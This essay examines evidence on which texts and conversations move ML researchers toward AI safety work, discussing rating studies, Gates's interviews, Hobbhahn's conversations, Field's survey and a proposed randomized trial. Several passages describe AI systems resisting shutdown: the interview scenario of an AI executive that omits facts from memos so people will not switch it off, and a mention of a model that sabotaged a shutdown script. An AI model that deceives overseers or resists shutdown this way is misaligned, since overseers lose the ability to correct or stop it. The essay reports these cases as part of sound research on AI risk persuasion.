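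Steinhardt initially sided mostly with the engineers, and he put the typical ML researcher's sympathy for the philosophers at about 0 percent. Starting from premises an engineer would accept, he argues that engineers should take thought experiments seriously. *Future ML systems will be qualitatively different* (Steinhardt, 2022) takes its first premise from the physicist Philip Anderson, who pointed out in 1972 that a large enough change in quantity can produce a change in kind. For example, cars move freely on a road until there are enough of them to cause a traffic jam. ML systems have already changed in kind as they grew, so Steinhardt expects them to do so again.

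Steinhardt concludes that some important failures won't appear in any existing system, so people who predict failures only by looking at existing systems would miss them. He also concludes that these failures may arrive too quickly for people to wait for them before acting. Comparing AI with human beings can mislead people too. Thought experiments provide a third point of comparison, but they have their own weaknesses.

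This is surprisingly close to Bostrom's treacherous turn. ML researchers who complained about philosophy gave their highest agreement ratings to a series that defends philosophy, perhaps because a fellow ML researcher had argued for it from the history of ML. However, readers gave a single score to the introduction and the first three posts together, so they may have agreed strongly with the first post and been indifferent to the third.

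Steinhardt's biggest disagreement with the philosophers comes in a later post, where he argues that well-chosen experiments on current systems can reveal a lot about future ones. Gates and Burns left that post out, so their readers saw only the introduction's summary of it. Experimentalists might have liked the post itself even better.

### Liking a text and changing one's mind

Gates and Burns tested neither a popular book nor an agenda paper. Russell's essay is only a loose substitute for *Human Compatible*, since a reader spends much less time with an argument in a few pages than in a book. Turner thought that much of *Superintelligence*'s effect on him came from having to consider the problem for a long time. One person who read the results wondered how *Unsolved Problems*, which they didn't test, would have scored.

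A high rating also doesn't mean that a text changed anyone's mind, because the three rating questions didn't cover whether readers now took AI risk more seriously or planned to change their research. Steinhardt writes little about AI risk, and most of it comes in the last of the posts the researchers read. A commenter pointed out that an article that wasn't about AI risk could have won.

An average can also hide the readers who matter most. Suppose 24 of 28 researchers give a text 3 points, and the other four give it 7 and change their research. Its average is about 3.6, so it ranks below a text that everyone gives 5 and soon forgets. Turner and Hyvärinen differed about as much as these two groups in their reactions to *Superintelligence*.

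Gates's talk did well, so it's hard to conclude that researchers simply reject the subject. In a closely related talk from the same year, Gates argued openly that misaligned AI poses an existential risk, then turned to the interviews. One viewer who skimmed the tested recording thought it dealt with alignment and existential risk throughout. The recording still came second, although Gates isn't an AI researcher. The audience may have found the subject easier to accept because they heard about it through other researchers' opinions, including their objections.

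Gates had an advantage over the other speakers, though, because the participants had been emailing Gates, who had not yet paid them. Gates found them quite willing to criticise and doubted that the advantage changed the results much.

All the participants also read the items in the same order. Someone who has just read one argument for AI risk may find the next version less informative or less strange. Gates and Burns could have averaged out this effect by shuffling the items for each reader.

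Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) put up a page for a seminar by Gates on the interviews. The page recommends *Human Compatible* and *The Precipice* and lists technical readings separately. Recording which list the audience opened would have been a useful small experiment.

### Gates's 97 interviews

Gates held the interviews in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT came out. According to *Interviews*, the project's overview page, Gates chose 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. The other five came through recommendations. The invitation didn't mention AI safety, so existing worries about it shouldn't have led people to accept. But Gates recalled that fewer than 5 percent of the conference authors usually replied, and suspected that those who did were unusually sociable, had time to spare or wanted the payment.

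The conversations began with people's own research and their hopes and fears for AI. Gates then asked whether anyone would ever build an AI general enough to work as a scientist or a chief executive, and if so when. About 75 percent said at some point in the conversation that this would happen. Of those, only 32 percent expected it in less than 50 years.

Next, Gates asked people to imagine an AI chief executive told to maximise profit without exploiting anyone or running out of money, and then asked whether it would do exactly what its designers intended. In the second part of the story, the AI has to send people a one-page memo before it carries out any big plan. It notices that people tend to shut it down when the memo contains certain facts, so it leaves them out, following the same reasoning as Russell's coffee robot.

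The researchers were split on both arguments. Of the 95 who responded to the first, 55 said at some point that it was valid and 58 that it was invalid, so at least 18 said both within an hour. Many of the objections resembled those of LeCun and Davis. People expected ordinary development or testing to deal with the problem, or thought designers wouldn't choose such a foolish objective. Seventeen said they worried more about misuse.

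Of the researchers interviewed, 76 percent had heard of AI safety, but only 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. Thirty people accepted the argument for alignment without having heard the term before, and those who knew the term were only slightly more likely to accept it. So unfamiliarity with the field wasn't much of an obstacle when someone explained the problem in person.

Gates contacted the researchers again five to six months later, and about 95 percent replied. Fifty-one percent said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent, or about 14 people, said it had led them to do something new at work. This is a strong result for a single conversation with a stranger.

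The evidence from Gates's interviews would be stronger with a comparison group. AI improved visibly during those months, and some researchers would have changed their minds without talking to Gates. Others may have answered favorably to be kind to a friendly interviewer. A new action at work could be anything from starting a research project to mentioning the conversation to a colleague. Gates also sent people reading material after at least some of the interviews, so the reading may explain part of the effect.

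Gates asked some of the researchers whether they might work on alignment. Of the 55 who answered, 13 (24 percent) were potentially interested. Gates was less likely to ask people who had rejected the arguments. If none of the 42 researchers who gave no answer was interested, the share is 13 percent of all 97.

Almost all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more, or would need a specific research question or some incentive. Agenda papers supply research questions, but apparently these people hadn't seen them or didn't remember them. Some of those who weren't interested wanted to see examples of the problem in current systems. Researchers now have more of these to show them, such as the model that sabotaged a shutdown script.

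Gates later tried to predict which conversations would have lasting effects from facts such as a researcher's demographic background, and describes the attempt as messy (*Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*, 2022). The interviews did show some differences between research areas. Fewer than half of those who worked on computer vision or language processing ever called the alignment argument valid. However, the groups were small, and results for other areas depended on how Gates's team classified people.

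### A neuroscientist and a professor

Most of the interviewees let Gates publish their transcripts anonymously. Gates released the first 11 in the post *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*. One reader commented that many AI researchers had read at least part of *Superintelligence*, and Gates replied that most of the interviewees from the conferences hadn't heard of alignment. Both could be right, because Bostrom mostly wrote about the "control problem", so someone could read half his book without learning the newer term.

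In *Interview with cvgig* (2022), an anonymous computational neuroscientist "completely" agrees that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended. The neuroscientist says that a tiny change to an image can make today's neural networks give a wildly different answer, and that such surprises would be much worse in a general system that deals with people over long periods. Amodei had hoped that ML researchers would connect small present failures to large future ones in this way.

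Even so, the neuroscientist had no plans to work on the problem. To change that, they would need strong evidence that general AI was close, or that their own research was adding to the danger. They had other interests and priorities, and called the problem "something to get to eventually". They had heard of AI safety but not of alignment, and they mentioned Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics but no book or paper on AI safety. At the end, they didn't think they had changed their mind about anything.

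David Duvenaud, an ML professor at the University of Toronto, was already much closer to the field. Asked about his motives in *Interview with David Duvenaud* (Gates, 2022), he called himself a hanger-on to the AI safety world and said its people were a large part of the attraction. He admired how honest they were with themselves. He had read a lot by Christiano and by Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, and had spent several hundred hours on safety research. He didn't mention Bostrom's or Russell's books, or *Concrete Problems*.

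Texts had influenced Duvenaud's ML research, though. He credited a probability theory textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes and the website of the AI pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber.

Duvenaud regretted abandoning several safety papers halfway. Typically, he would identify a problem but could only state it clearly and demonstrate it in a toy world. For instance, a system that learns what people want by watching them might see a driver crash and conclude that the driver wanted to crash. After a while the idea would seem too obvious to publish, but then someone else would write the same paper and it would prove useful. Hyvärinen's first reaction to *Concrete Problems* was similar. Problems simple enough for a newcomer to start on can look trivial to trained researchers.

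Neither of them named a book, but Gates didn't ask what they had read about AI risk, so this is only weak evidence that they hadn't read one.

### Hobbhahn's conversations

Hobbhahn's own route into AI safety began with *Superintelligence*, but he learned to start conversations with other academics very differently. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (2022) draws on between 100 and 200 conversations he had during his master's degree and doctorate, mostly with doctoral students, counting short chats, talks and group meetings. At two gatherings of ML doctoral students, he presented a poster, made in about an hour, that invited questions about AI safety.

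When he opened with existential risk, people were less likely to take him seriously. He sympathised, because he was sceptical of people who said fertiliser would lead to human extinction. He couldn't think of a detailed mechanism for that, and he thought ML researchers who knew of none for AI would assume he wanted attention.

People were more interested when he began with a technical problem, such as how little anyone understands what happens inside a neural network. He often asked them to consider how good GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, already was. Then he asked where a similar system might be in ten years, and what could go wrong if nobody understood or controlled it. This usually convinced them that someone should work on the problem, though many still found deliberate misuse, such as state surveillance, more plausible than accidents.

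Hobbhahn found that doctoral students and postdocs tended to take papers seriously, even ones that hadn't been peer reviewed, but not blog posts. This supports Amodei and his colleagues' decision to make their case in a paper. It also suggests that many ML readers would have stopped reading before the first argument if the same ideas had appeared on LessWrong.

Many people asked Hobbhahn how they could contribute, and he suggested topics near their own, such as reward design for someone who worked on reinforcement learning. But they often preferred to describe their existing research so that it sounded more like safety, which Hobbhahn admitted he had done himself. Even those who agreed that the problem was very big, and knew they could help, rarely changed what they worked on.

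They had good reasons for caution, because doctoral students need publications and in 2022 many academics still regarded AI safety as unserious or too abstract. Professors were the quickest to dismiss the subject, although Hobbhahn spoke to only a handful. He eventually stopped trying to convert people and instead explained why some researchers worried and showed them a few possible next steps. He knew of people who had entered AI safety because of these conversations, but he didn't say how many.

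Hobbhahn didn't assign his openings at random or keep a tally. During those years, language models improved, he became more senior, and his explanations got better, so if he used the extinction opening mostly in the early years, it would look less effective than it was. People who stop at a poster about AI safety are also more curious than those who walk past it.

He found that detailed arguments about how deep learning could go wrong, such as Cotra's, usually worked well, but Gates and Burns's readers rated Cotra's essay near the bottom. Perhaps the argument works better in conversation, where a listener can interrupt and get an answer from a fellow doctoral student. People also find it easier to give an essay a low score than to tell someone in person that their argument is weak.

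### Field's survey

Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) compared different versions of the case by random assignment, which neither Gates nor Hobbhahn did. (P(doom) is a half-joking term for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) The comparison was part of a survey of 111 AI experts. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written NeurIPS papers. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, and roughly one in ten worked on AI safety.

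The respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly". A computer then assigned each of them one of four short readings:

- Russell's "Of Myths and Moonshine", which Gates and Burns had also used.
- "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" by the computer scientist Bill Joy, a warning that deals mainly with other technologies.
- *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, with a vivid account of the near future.
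- A news article from *WIRED* about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither general AI nor existential risk and served as the baseline.

Afterwards, respondents rated the same statements again. Their concern rose slightly on average, but the change was too small to rule out chance, and no reading clearly did better than the others. They found Russell's the most plausible and convincing. One respondent, asked about the weakest part of a reading, saw "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

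The experiment could have detected only a large effect. 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If the changes in their answers to a statement had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points on the five-point scale, the average changes in two groups of 22 would have to differ by about half a point to be distinguishable from chance. A difference that large would arise if one text moved half its readers by a full point and the other moved none. Field-builders would be delighted if a text made one in ten researchers take AI risk noticeably more seriously, but if each of those researchers moved by one point, the average would shift by only 0.1.

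Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. *Superintelligence* did much to spread the idea of instrumental convergence, and *Concrete Problems* did the same for scalable oversight. In this sample, 21 percent (about 23 people) knew the term "instrumental convergence" well or fairly well, and 23 percent (about 26 people) knew "scalable oversight", too small a difference to be meaningful. Among academics, 70 percent had at most heard of instrumental convergence and 63 percent had at most heard of scalable oversight. So most of these researchers had not learned the terms from the book or the paper, although some may have known the ideas under other names.

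People who knew AI safety terms tended to be more worried. Of those familiar with scalable oversight, 15 percent thought people could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41 percent of the rest. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

The roughly ten safety researchers in the sample account for part of that gap. If all ten knew the term and none believed in the off switch, the four who did believe in it were among the other 16 people who knew the term. That is 25 percent, which shrinks the gap from 26 points to 16. The remaining difference could also arise because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it.

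About 77 percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, while 43 percent thought people generally overstated such risks. The two figures add up to 120 percent, so at least a fifth of respondents must have held both views.

### A decisive trial

To find out whether popular books, agenda papers or online essays draw the most ML researchers into AI safety, a study would have to assign the texts at random and wait to see who changes direction. The organisers could recruit as Gates did, choosing conference authors at random and leaving AI safety out of the invitation. They would first record what each person had already read and was working on. One group would get *Superintelligence* or *Human Compatible*, another *Concrete Problems* or *Unsolved Problems*, and a third a set of online essays. A fourth would read something unrelated, to show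 how many people change direction without reading any of these texts.

A fifth group should get a book followed by an agenda paper. Turner got his motivation from a book and his first project from an agenda paper, so a trial that tested the two only separately could miss the combination that worked for him.

The organisers would have to count everyone they assigned to a text, including those who gave up on it. A book takes many hours longer than a paper, so comparing only the people who finished would bring back a selection effect. Hyvärinen, who returned *Superintelligence* to the library the first time, should count as one of its readers.

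Ratings taken straight after reading would be useful but secondary. After two years, judges would examine each participant's publications, grant applications and current projects without knowing which text that person had received. They would also need to ask participants about their motives, since many researchers with no interest in AI risk work on human feedback or robustness. The organisers should also measure harm, for instance by inviting everyone to a later talk on AI safety and comparing how many in each group refused.

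Such a trial would need a lot of people. If a share p₁ of the control group changes direction and a share p₂ of the readers does, the usual estimate for each group is:

number of people = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference at the conventional 5 percent threshold. The shares in the table are invented.

| Outcome | Control group | Readers | People needed in each group |
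|---|---|---|---|
| Moves into safety research within two years | 2% | 4% | About 1,140 |
| Moves into safety research within two years | 2% | 10% | About 135 |
| Accepts a meeting with a safety researcher | 10% | 20% | About 200 |

Five groups of 1,140 make 5,700 people. If 5 percent of those invited agreed to take part, as in Gates's interviews, the organisers would have to invite 114,000 researchers. A study that measured an earlier step, such as accepting a meeting, would need far fewer participants, so a funder could afford it. But Hobbhahn met many academics who were happy to talk and then carried on as before, so accepting a meeting might predict very little about what researchers later work on.

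A smaller experiment could test whether the author matters more than the argument. A commenter on the rating study proposed showing ML researchers the same essays under different authors' names. If Cotra's essay scored much higher under a famous ML researcher's name, the complaint that it is "too philosophical" would partly be a reaction to an unfamiliar author. The organisers would have to tell participants about the deception afterwards. Another test could give all participants the same technical essay but add an opening paragraph about extinction for half of them. This would be a simple way to check Hobbhahn's advice about openings.

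Prior exposure would remain a problem. Three quarters of Gates's interviewees had already heard of AI safety in early 2022, and it has often been in the news since ChatGPT came out. A trial today could measure what one more text adds for researchers who have already heard some version of the argument, but not how *Superintelligence* affected a typical ML researcher in 2014.
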